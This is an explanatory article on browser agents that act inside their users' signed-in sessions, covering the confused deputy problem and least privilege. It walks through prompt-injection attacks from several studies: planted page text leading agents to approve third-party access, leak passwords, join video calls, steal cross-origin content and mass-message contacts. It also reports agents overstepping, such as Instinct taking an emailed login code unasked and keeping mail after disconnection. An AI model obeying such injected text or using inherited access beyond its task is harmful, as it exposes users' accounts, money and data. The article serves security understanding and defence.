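# Browser agents that inherit their user's permissions: how they cause damage, and how least privilege could limit it

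## What is a browser agent, and whose permissions does it use?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it has finished the task the user described. Several companies began selling such agents to the public in 2025, for jobs such as shopping, booking travel, updating office software and handling mail. Many work in a browser where the user has already signed in to the relevant services, so they can do more or less whatever the user can.

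In a typical job, a user who is signed in to a webmail site asks the agent to archive the newsletters and flag anything that needs a reply. The agent reads the list of messages, ticks the newsletters and clicks "Archive". The click makes the browser send the mail site's server a request containing the archive command, the identifiers of the messages and a code that the site issued when the user signed in. The server uses the code to find the user's account, then archives the messages.

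The browser would have sent the same request if the user had clicked "Archive", and nothing in the request records whether a person or a program clicked the button. The same code would also have let the agent delete the newsletters or forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. OpenAI warns users in *Computer Use*, a help page for its Codex app, that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account.

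### How the agent works

A browser agent has three parts: a language model, a browser, and a piece of software that passes material between the two, which developers call a harness. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for people who build agents, sets out the cycle they run through:

1. The harness gives the model the user's task and the current page, as a screenshot or as text taken from the page.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click at a certain position, some words to type, or a scroll.
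3. The harness carries out those actions in the browser, in order.
4. The harness captures the page as it now stands and sends it back to the model, which picks the next action.

The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer and no further action. A US appeals court described Comet, the browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, in much the same way. According to the court, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

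The model in this arrangement usually runs in a data centre and returns only a description of a click. The browser, not the model, sends the request to the mail site, and it attaches the user's sign-in code as it would to any other request. The agent therefore needs no password or account of its own.

The user states the task once, at the start, while new page content arrives on every turn. After twenty turns in an inbox, strangers may have written most of what the model has read.

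### Who the website thinks is there

A website normally stores the sign-in code in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser saves and sends back with later requests to that site. The *session* is the browser state, mainly cookies, that lets a website recognise a signed-in user. Anyone with a copy of that state can often act as the user without the password. For this reason, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a notice about the closure of its Atlas browser, tells users to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data.

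A browser usually holds many sessions at once. It separates sites by *origin*, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address, so a mail site and a shop with different host names have different origins. Under the same-origin policy, the browser stops a script on one origin from reading the pages of another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that an agent can read a page on one origin and act on a different one in its next step, which makes it a channel between sites that the browser otherwise keeps apart.

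When the archive request arrives, the mail site makes two checks. *Authentication* establishes who is making the request, and *authorisation* determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence the unit it holds accountable. For the mail site, the principal is the user. The site doesn't check the agent separately. The agent has *inherited permissions*, meaning the access it gets by acting inside its user's session or with its user's credentials.

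Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, alleging that the assistant shopped in customers' password-protected accounts, at the customers' direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon also complained that the tool's requests resembled ordinary browser activity (Ballard Spahr, 2026). In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit reversed on 4 August. It reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help, according to the summary in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. The ruling concerns Amazon's chances under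 two computer-access statutes, not who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Some agents identify themselves to websites. OpenAI signs the requests of its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, so that security services used by websites can recognise them. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists no documented way for Comet to identify itself to sites. The entry cites outside reports that Comet sends the same browser label as Chrome, and notes that its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. A site's operator may still guess from the rhythm of the clicks that a program is at work, but that doesn't show which actions the user asked for.

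### The confused deputy

The session gives the agent what security researchers call *ambient authority*, which applies to whatever a program requests, even though the request doesn't show why the program is entitled to it. Most desktop software works this way. When a word processor requests a file from the operating system, it gives only the file's name, and the system opens the file if the user who started the program is allowed to open it. The system doesn't check why the program requested that file or who suggested the name.

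*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, describes how this can go wrong even when the program has no bug. Tymshare, a company whose customers ran programs on shared computers, offered a compiler, which translates code that people write into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

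Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some customers might be entitled to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare did let the compiler specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew its authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Such a program is a *confused deputy*, meaning that it has legitimate authority that another party leads it to misuse.

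Hardy preferred to solve this with *capabilities*. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that its holder is authorized to access it. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

Hossen applies the analysis to browser agents, with the user's session in place of the compiler's licence and the author of a web page in place of the customer who typed the file name. In one of Hossen's test scenarios, a user asks only for a summary of a page. A note on that page leads the agent to a consent screen on another origin, where it approves a third party's access to the user's account. The agent had the authority to do this because it was using the user's session, and nothing checked whether the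 approval was part of the task.

Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which would have overwritten the billing file every time somebody named it, a language model can refuse a request that looks wrong, and a page that misleads one model may fail against another. Research on browser agents therefore reports how often attacks succeed, whereas Hardy needed only one example. Simply training the model to refuse suspicious requests more often is a weak defence, because the agent still has the same authority whenever the model fails to refuse.

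The model is usually misled by *prompt injection*, which is text in a page, message or file that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the page's content in one input, and has to work out which words carry the user's authority. OpenAI tells developers to expect several forms of injection, including instructions inserted into a page and interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system. It counts only the user's direct instructions as permission. When an agent reads the user's inbox, an attacker can attempt an injection by sending an email, without special access.

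An agent can also do damage without an attacker. If it mistakes a client's monthly update for a newsletter and deletes it, no one has misled the agent, so Hardy's term does not apply. But whether the agent makes a mistake or is attacked, it acts through the same session, and what that session allows limits the harm it can do.

### Least privilege

The usual answer to excess authority is *least privilege*, the principle that a program should hold only the access its present task requires. The principle is older than Hardy's essay, and Saltzer and Schroeder gave its best-known statement in 1975. It is attractive for browser agents because it doesn't depend on the model being right. If an agent has no permission to send email, it can't send any, even if it misreads the task or someone tricks it.

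For the inbox, least privilege would let the agent read, archive and flag messages, but not send or delete them or change the account's settings. It would also restrict the agent to the mail site, so that it could not use the bank account where the user is also signed in. An ordinary web session is not built to be divided like this, because it belongs to the user, who may do all of those things. The user's request also leaves some limits unclear. If the request is "Flag anything that needs a reply", the agent cannot tell from it whether it may open attachments or follow a link to find out what a sender wants.

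### The products in late 2026

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025, at first only to subscribers to its most expensive plan. It dropped that restriction in October 2025, and by March 2026 Comet ran on Windows, macOS, Android and Apple's mobile devices, according to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet*. Comet's assistant can book hotels, send emails and complete purchases, according to Shrivastava's *Perplexity's Comet browser arrives on Apple iPad with multi-window feature*. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that since September 2026 Perplexity has required separate "Computer" credits to let the assistant control the browser, which has annoyed paying subscribers.

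OpenAI launched a rival browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. In July 2026 the company set 9 August as the day Atlas would stop working. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the change as a reshuffle that moved Atlas's functions, including the agent, into a ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser and a second browser on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension, which is the version closest to the inbox example. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, it is for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser, on sites such as Gmail. By default, it asks before using each new website. Chrome requests much broader permissions at installation, which may include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites, so the narrower limit comes from OpenAI's software.

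At first, the cloud browser could not sign in to anything. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026. The browser has its own cookies and does not use the sessions on the user's device. But after the user signs in to a site through it, that session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

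Anthropic offers its model Claude as a browser extension, while Google and Microsoft have added assistants to their existing browsers, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge.

The newest products are personal agents that keep working after the user has closed the app. OpenAI introduced its version, Dots, in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December. A Dot has its own virtual computer, connects to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and can sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved in a password manager, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI says Dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given and still check before important actions.

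On 8 September 2026, Meta announced its own agent, Muse, which also has a computer and browser in the cloud and is launching first in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and users who connect an email account choose whether Muse may only read mail or also send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. These are Meta's descriptions of its own product, but the option to allow reading without sending gives users finer control than the webmail site's cookie can.

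## How does the user's access reach the agent?

Muse can offer a read-only mail setting because it reaches the mailbox through a *connector*, a link to a service through that service's programming interface. An agent that works on the webmail site itself has no such setting, because it uses the user's cookie. An agent can also get access when a password manager fills in a login for it, or when the user types one into a browser on the agent maker's servers. Many products use several of these routes, so a user who closes one may leave another open.

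In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Georgia Tech security researcher Veronica Rivera compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. She says the harm an agent can do depends on which keys you hand over.

### The browser the user already has

The most direct route is through the user's live browser session. Once the user installs an extension in their everyday browser or turns on the browser's built-in assistant, the agent can act on sites where the user is already signed in.

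Besides cookies, the agent inherits the camera and microphone permissions the user has given to sites, and the browser often fills in saved passwords for it. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted a hostile comment on a travel page and tested an extension called Do Browser on it. The agent joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on. This attack works only if the user has previously let the meeting site use both, because the browser then applies that permission to the agent's visit.

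### Three set-ups compared

Shapira and colleagues sort browser agents into three types, according to where the browser runs and what it starts with.

An *extension-based agent* works inside the user's own browser and inherits its sessions. A *local clean-browser agent* opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the cookies or saved passwords of the user's usual browser. It isn't signed in to any site until the user logs in or supplies a password for the task, but it can still open files on the computer. A *remote isolated agent* runs on another machine and starts without the user's sessions or files.

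Some remote agents let the user enter credentials, then store them for later use. *Mind the Web* gives the example of Operator, which OpenAI released in early 2025. OpenAI's current cloud browser, which stays signed in between tasks, also fits this description.

The researchers also list nine kinds of harm that a hostile page could cause, with the conditions for each. Five depend on something the agent has inherited: switching on the camera, extracting private data, hijacking credentials, copying local files and acting in the user's name. The other four need no special access, so a page could make any agent stop early, run in a loop, visit a misleading site or give the user a false answer. The last column of the table shows how many of the nine apply to each set-up.

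| Set-up | Product tested | Accounts open to the agent | Files on the user's computer | Kinds of harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | Do Browser | Every site where the user is signed in | If the user allows it | 9 |
| Clean local browser | Browser Use | Those the user signs in to for the task | Yes | 8 |
| Remote browser that keeps sign-ins | OpenAI Operator | Those the user has signed in to there, now or earlier | No | 7 |
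| Remote browser that keeps nothing | OpenOperator | None | No | 4 |

The counts show which kinds of harm are possible but don't measure how likely or serious they are. The clean local browser scores worse than the remote browser that keeps sign-ins only because the local one can open local files, and it may well expose fewer accounts. The count drops most in the last row, where the agent has no account to misuse. Once the user signs in to a single site in a remote browser, three of the five inherited harms become possible again, at least on that site.

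This scheme covers only browsers. Muse and Dots also have connectors, so a user can infer little about their overall access from the fact that their browsers run on a remote machine.

### Logins typed into a remote browser

A remote browser starts without the user's cookies, so someone has to sign in. The Hindustan Times column *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* reports that two of the three personal agents its writer tested, Muse and Dots, show a live view of their browser and let the user take over to type a login or payment details. The third, Instinct, offers neither. It is an invitation-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, and users give it jobs by text message or phone call.

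According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, Instinct runs on a cloud computer that stores the user's credentials, and it uses them to log in to websites. If a site asks for a second proof of identity, Instinct texts the user for the code and enters it. Fingerprint sells bot detection to websites, so it has an interest in presenting such agents as a problem.

This route lets the user choose which accounts the agent can access, whereas an extension can start with access to all of them. But the session is now on a company's computer, where the agent can keep using it after the user shuts the laptop. Signing out on the laptop usually leaves the remote session running, although many sites have a command that ends every session at once.

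### Passwords the agent never sees

On 16 July 2026, the password-manager company 1Password announced a way for Anthropic's Claude to sign in to websites without seeing the password. Until then, according to *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), a user whose agent reached a login page had to give the agent the password or do the task themselves.

Under the new 1Password arrangement, Claude sends a request to the app on the user's Mac, naming the site and optionally giving a reason. The app shows the user the matching logins. The user approves one, picks another or refuses, and confirms the choice with a biometric check such as a fingerprint. Claude then stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the password and any one-time code, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, the extension clears the fields before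 Claude resumes reading the page.

Claude sees the name of the login, the username and the web addresses saved with it. According to 1Password's description of the security model, 1Password's extension fills a login only on a site that matches those addresses. It discards its copy when the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass, whichever comes first. While an agent controls a tab, Agentic Mode hides the extension's buttons and menus in that tab so that the agent can't use them to reach other logins. Agentic Mode is on by default, even for users who have not set up the sign-in arrangement with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, that arrangement is in beta for paying customers on macOS who also use Claude's Chrome extension.

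These are the two companies' accounts of their own product, but the design addresses a known weakness. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Do Browser uncovered a Facebook password that the browser had filled in, then sent it to the attacker's server. Claude never receives the password, so it can't give it away. 1Password also won't fill in the password on a fake login page, because the address doesn't match.

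Claude can do the same things on a website whether the user typed the password, Claude typed it or 1Password filled it in, because the website grants access based on the cookie it issues at sign-in. Suppose a business owner asks Claude to summarize revenue from the payment service Stripe, one of the examples in the announcement. Once the owner approves the use of the Stripe login, Claude can do anything the owner could do on the site, regardless of the reason it gave in the request.

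1Password lists this among its accepted risks. Its guarantees cover how it stores, releases and fills in the login, but it relies on the agent's own safeguards for what the agent does once signed in. The announcement's claim that Claude gets only the access it needs is therefore fair for the password vault, where Claude can't access the other logins, but not for the account Claude signs in to.

The time limit has a similar gap because it applies to 1Password's copy of the login, while the website sets how long the cookie lasts. Claude's extension also works in the user's own browser, where the user is often already signed in. In that case, no login page appears and 1Password doesn't prompt the user.

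Shapira and colleagues note that an attacker could have an agent with an active session start a password reset or send the recovery details to the attacker's address. Where a site permits this, the attacker doesn't need the old password.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, makes the same complaint about password vaults in general: agents obtain passwords through them and then operate without restriction. Bhargava would prefer to give agents their own identities with limited permissions. Descope works in that market, but the point about sessions holds regardless.

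### Connectors and what they leave behind

To set up a connector, the user signs in to the service once and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token, a code that the agent's software sends with each request. The token works without an open browser and normally keeps working until the user or the service withdraws it. It can also grant fewer rights than a cookie if the service offers narrower permissions.

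Users can switch a connector off, but this doesn't recover what the agent has already copied. In August 2026 Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later it summarised her emails. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, the connector was off and Instinct was using messages it had stored earlier. When Vo asked for an explanation, the bot replied that it kept the emails in plain text for later searches, according to Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor that collected early complaints about Instinct on its blog.

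After a user disconnects a service, Instinct's terms of service let the company keep using data it has already indexed, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*. The company later added a setting to delete this data. The Hindustan Times columnist advises anyone who stops using an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect the accounts.

Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. A user who revokes access an hour later can prevent further reading and actions but can't take back the history the agent has already copied.

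### What a mailbox opens

Email accounts deserve more caution than most because other services use them to check who someone is. Bhargava puts email first among the things to be careful about handing over, since so many accounts rely on it for password resets.

Suppose a user gives a browser agent access to their mailbox but not to their account at an online shop. The agent enters the user's email address on the shop's login page and clicks the link for a forgotten password. The shop emails a reset link, and the agent uses it to choose a new password and sign in. The reset followed the shop's normal procedure, and the agent was allowed to read the mailbox.

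The agent needs only permission to read mail for this. A read-only setting like Muse's stops an agent from writing to the user's contacts, but the agent can still see reset links when they arrive. The permission list that the user approved for the mailbox doesn't name the shop or any other account that depends on the mailbox. Disconnecting the mailbox afterwards doesn't end a session that the agent has already opened elsewhere.

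One-time codes have the same weakness when a service sends them by email. The code is meant to show that the person signing in also controls the mailbox, but an agent that can read the mailbox can supply the code itself. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that Instinct had taken a login code from a user's Gmail without asking. Captain Compliance reports that a tester, Anita Kirkovska, said Instinct had pulled a sign-up code from email, which may be the same event.

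Taking the code may well have helped with the user's task. But when Instinct has to text the user for a code, as Fingerprint describes, the user learns that the agent is about to log in to an account and can decline to reply. If the mailbox is connected, the agent can fetch the code itself, and the user loses that chance to stop it.

An agent with access to a mailbox can't get into an account with an emailed link alone if the service also requires a physical security key or a code from an authenticator app. Some banks and employers require one of these, but many everyday accounts don't, and few people could list all the accounts that depend on their main email address.

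An agent can also gain access to other apps indirectly, through a phone's notifications. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee who was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse's default settings let it read Android notifications, which show incoming messages. Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Meta replied that Muse accesses other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Both accounts can be true if a user grants access to notifications without realising that this includes private messages.

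### Why makers choose inheritance

Giving each agent its own limited access to each service would be safer, but every service would first have to build support for it. Inheriting the user's access works immediately, because a site that accepts the user's cookie or password will usually accept the agent's clicks, so the agent's maker needs no agreement with the site. Libero Quotidiano explains that Spear Street trained Instinct's model to use a phone and a computer as a person would, which lets it work with services that have no programming interface.

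A user's login can give an agent access even when the site's operator objects. In October 2026, Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, citing Axios, described agents using customers' logins to enter accounts without the banks' agreement. Some banks have blocked the agents, and many are trying to limit them to read-only access. Axios also reported, citing unnamed sources inside the banks, that some agents had acted without instructions.

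Inheriting the user's access also means the user does not have to set up a second account for the agent. The agent can use the delivery address, payment card and order history already saved in the user's account. A new account would start without them, and the agent could not use it to return something the user had bought through the existing one.

An extension also takes less work to set up, because it runs in the browser the user already has and the user doesn't need to sign in to each site again. People moving to a new browser when OpenAI closed Atlas did have to, because OpenAI told them they could not import active sessions. Ease of use matters commercially. The Hindustan Times columnist thinks personal agents have caught on partly because they no longer require technical knowledge, and Reuters put Muse's downloads at more than 10 million within about two months of its launch.

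Users bear much of the risk. Engadget warns that a customer whose agent moves money wrongly is unlikely to get it back from the bank, because sharing the login makes the transfer count as voluntary. This is Engadget's interpretation of the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, not a court's.

### What a signed-out agent can still do

The user can avoid all of this by keeping the agent signed out and its connectors off. The agent can still read the public web, which is enough for many useful tasks. Bhargava says product research and comparison are the most useful jobs he has given an agent, and he considers the risk low because the agent only gathers information.

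A signed-out agent can't do anything that depends on an account, such as sorting the user's inbox, checking a bank balance, claiming a refund or cancelling a subscription. It also can't see the user's past orders or saved preferences, so its suggestions may fit less well. Both examples in 1Password's announcement, redeeming an audiobook credit and summarising a firm's revenue, require a login.

Some jobs can be split so that only the user has to sign in. The agent can search for a flight while signed out and give the user a link, and the user can then sign in and pay. For an occasional purchase, this takes the user a few minutes. Splitting the job doesn't help with an inbox, where even the first step needs access to the account.

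A signed-out agent can still mislead its user. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a planted comment led Operator to summarise information about New York instead of the page on European cities it had been asked about. This attack did not require an account. A user who trusts a false answer about flights may buy the wrong ticket themselves.

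## Why do the web's existing protections not contain the agent?

People often stay signed in to their bank while browsing unfamiliar sites. This is mostly safe because the browser stops one site's code from reading another site's data, and well-built sites reject requests triggered by another site. These protections still work when an agent uses the browser, but they guard against hostile code and leave it to the user to move information between sites. An agent can move that information itself, and plain text on a page can mislead it into doing so.

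### What the same-origin policy prevents

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains the policy with the example of a user who has a bank's website open in one tab and a hostile site in another. The hostile page can run scripts, small programs that the browser downloads with the page. If one of those scripts tries to read the balance in the bank's tab, the browser blocks it because the two pages have different origins. The script also can't change anything on the bank's page or read its cookies. The same applies if the hostile page embeds the bank's site in a frame.

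Browsers have had this policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Roesner recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to an attack.

The same-origin policy restricts reading more than sending. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, explains that one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive any from it. A ban on sending would also ban links between sites.

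### How the agent carries data and commands across

The same-origin policy doesn't stop a user from reading an account number in their bank's tab and typing it into another site's tab. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the policy targets transfers by scripts. It allows copying and pasting by a person, who knows what they are moving and where.

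A browser agent does the same thing automatically. The text it read on the bank's site stays in the history that the model receives at every step, so the model can use it when the agent fills in a form on another site. The browser doesn't block this, because no script has crossed from one origin to the other.

The agent can carry commands the other way, as in Hossen's test with the consent screen. It may read a prompt injection on the hostile page and act on it in the bank's tab.

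Data can also pass from one site to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on that page. If the page embeds another site, the agent may include that site's content in the summary, which reveals it to the outer site.

Even a single page usually mixes material from several parties. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 across the thousand most popular sites. The browser tracks which frame each document belongs to. But in a screenshot or text version of the page, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button appear side by side, and the model can't reliably identify who supplied each one.

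Websites defend against *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside another site's page, often by hiding it in a comment. The site strips out anything in the comment that a browser might run as code, and it can also give the browser a list of approved sources for scripts. Shapira and colleagues note that neither measure affects prompt injection, because a prompt injection runs no script. A site can't delete every instruction from its comments either, because readers often write instructions for one another.

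Other safeguards depend on a person being at the keyboard. As Iqbal notes, browsers restrict pop-ups until the user has clicked or typed something, require the user's permission before a site can use the camera, and display the site's address. An agent can click for the user, and a user who has left the agent to work alone isn't checking the address.

### Request forgery and the genuine form

The same-origin policy lets sites send requests to each other, which makes *cross-site request forgery* possible. In this attack, a hostile site makes the browser send a request under the user's login. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, describes a user who signs in to a bank and then visits an attacker's page. The page contains a hidden copy of the bank's transfer form, already filled in with the attacker as recipient, and a script that submits it as soon as the page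 loads. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie to the request, the bank recognises the cookie and transfers the money. The attack works even though the attacker's page can't read the bank's reply.

The usual defence is a *CSRF token*, an unpredictable value that the bank hides in the form on its own transfer page. The bank accepts a transfer only if the request includes that value. The attacker can't guess the token, and the same-origin policy stops the attacker's script from reading it off the bank's page.

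According to MDN, the browser can also label the request to show the bank whether it came from the bank's own pages or from another site. And the bank can mark its cookie so that the browser leaves it out of requests that start on other sites.

Now suppose the attacker's page contains a prompt injection instead of a hidden form, and the agent follows it:

1. The agent opens the bank's site in the browser where the user is signed in.
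2. It goes to the transfer page, and the bank serves the genuine form with a valid token.
3. It enters the attacker's account as the recipient and clicks the button.
4. The browser sends the form with the token and the cookie, and labels the request as coming from the bank's own page.

The request correctly passes every check because it did come from the bank's form. The strictest cookie setting only delays the agent. The browser withholds the cookie when the agent follows a link from the hostile page to the bank, but sends it once the agent clicks something within the bank's site. The bank could still prevent the transfer by requiring a fresh code from an authenticator app before paying a new recipient, provided the agent can't obtain the code.

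### Seven browsers tested

Whether an agent can do this depends on what its maker lets it read and do. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it operate web pages.

They asked what the agent reads, including whether it reads embedded frames, other tabs, hidden text and pages personalised for the user. They also asked whether it reads what the user has typed, types into pages itself, follows instructions it finds on them or runs its own scripts. Finally, they asked whether information from one chat turns up in another.

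To find out what an agent had read, the researchers built pages on two domains about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. One page mentioned cats, and the page embedded in it mentioned horses. If the agent's answer included horses, it had read the embedded page. When an agent didn't do what the researchers asked, they retried at least three times in new chats. They counted a single success as a yes, so the results show what each agent did at least once, not how often.

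| Product | Reads embedded pages from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page at the user's request | Reads passwords hidden behind dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
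| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The products that ignored embedded pages from other origins also ignored those from the same origin, so they weren't applying the same-origin policy. Firefox's design limited its agent, which received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. A prompt injection can't make a model reveal text it never received. For several other products, the researchers couldn't tell whether the software prevented an action or the model declined to take it.

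They then built a working attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. A prompt injection leads the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and enter it into a form on the attacker's page. The form submits automatically, and the attacker receives the other site's content.

The attack also worked in reverse, with an embedded page stealing from the page around it. The researchers worry more about this version because the attacker doesn't have to embed a sensitive site. Many such sites refuse to appear inside another site's page, or appear there without the user's login. A hostile advertisement on a webmail page would already have the user's messages around it. Both demonstrations used the researchers' own test pages and a simplified injection.

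Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read embedded pages from other origins and could type into a page, so they met the preconditions for the same theft. All three refused the researchers' simple injection, and the researchers didn't try to develop a better one. The study therefore shows that a successful injection could have crossed the boundary between origins in these products, but not that anyone had found one.

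The same four products could also have followed one site's instructions to act on another. Only Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts in any page, which would make such an attack more dangerous. In a demonstration, it followed instructions from an embedded page and altered the page that contained it, but only after the user confirmed the action.

Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported in August 2026 that researchers at Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in finding vulnerabilities, had asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Instructions on the newsletter's page led Atlas to message every contact in the user's signed-in WhatsApp account. OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app.

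Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in products like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Persuasive text can mislead a model but has no effect on the browser's own check. A bank that follows all the web's standards can therefore still depend on the model's judgement.

Chat memory adds a weakness that requires no injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from several pages the researchers had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might similarly remember a phone number from a fake bank site and later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

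The researchers notified all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research with gifts.

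The paper recommends that users avoid browser agents for now. In a Q&A for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Atlas has since closed and the other products may have changed, so the table shows the products as they were in early 2026. The more capable agents were riskier, and a maker that wants an agent to work across sites can't simply adopt Firefox's design.

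### Four zones and four violations

In January 2026, Trail of Bits, which sells security assessments, reported successful attacks on several products in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The report doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't check which ones were vulnerable or whether the makers have fixed them.

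The company divides an agent's surroundings into four *trust zones*. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers usually run the model. Each website the user visits is a browsing origin, with its own private data. The external network is everything else on the internet, including attackers' sites. Data can move between these zones in four harmful ways:

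- **Injection** brings untrusted material into the chat, for example when the agent opens a web page or a PDF.
- **Context in** brings private data from a website into the chat, and from there to the company that runs the model.
- **Reverse context in** uses material from the chat to change the user's state in the browser, such as which account is signed in.
- **Context out** sends data from the chat to the external network, where an attacker may be able to read it.

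Injection alone made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding context out let the researchers extract details from the user's chat. With context in as well, the agent fetched data from another site where the user was signed in and passed it to the attacker. Trail of Bits compares this to request forgery because the agent automatically reused the user's cookies. In a variation, the agent inferred the user's location from personalised search results and leaked it.

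"Reverse context in" produced a less obvious attack. When a user asked for a summary of a page, the agent silently signed them in to the attacker's account. If the user mistook the account for their own, the attacker could see anything they entered there. The researchers also found that an attacker could fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites.

Limiting the agent to approved websites didn't reliably prevent leaks. Researchers still got data out through web searches and through the lookups a browser makes to find a site's server.

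In another test, they sent a direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, it leaked the names of contacts or parts of other messages. The hostile message and the private data were on the same origin, so the same-origin policy didn't separate them.

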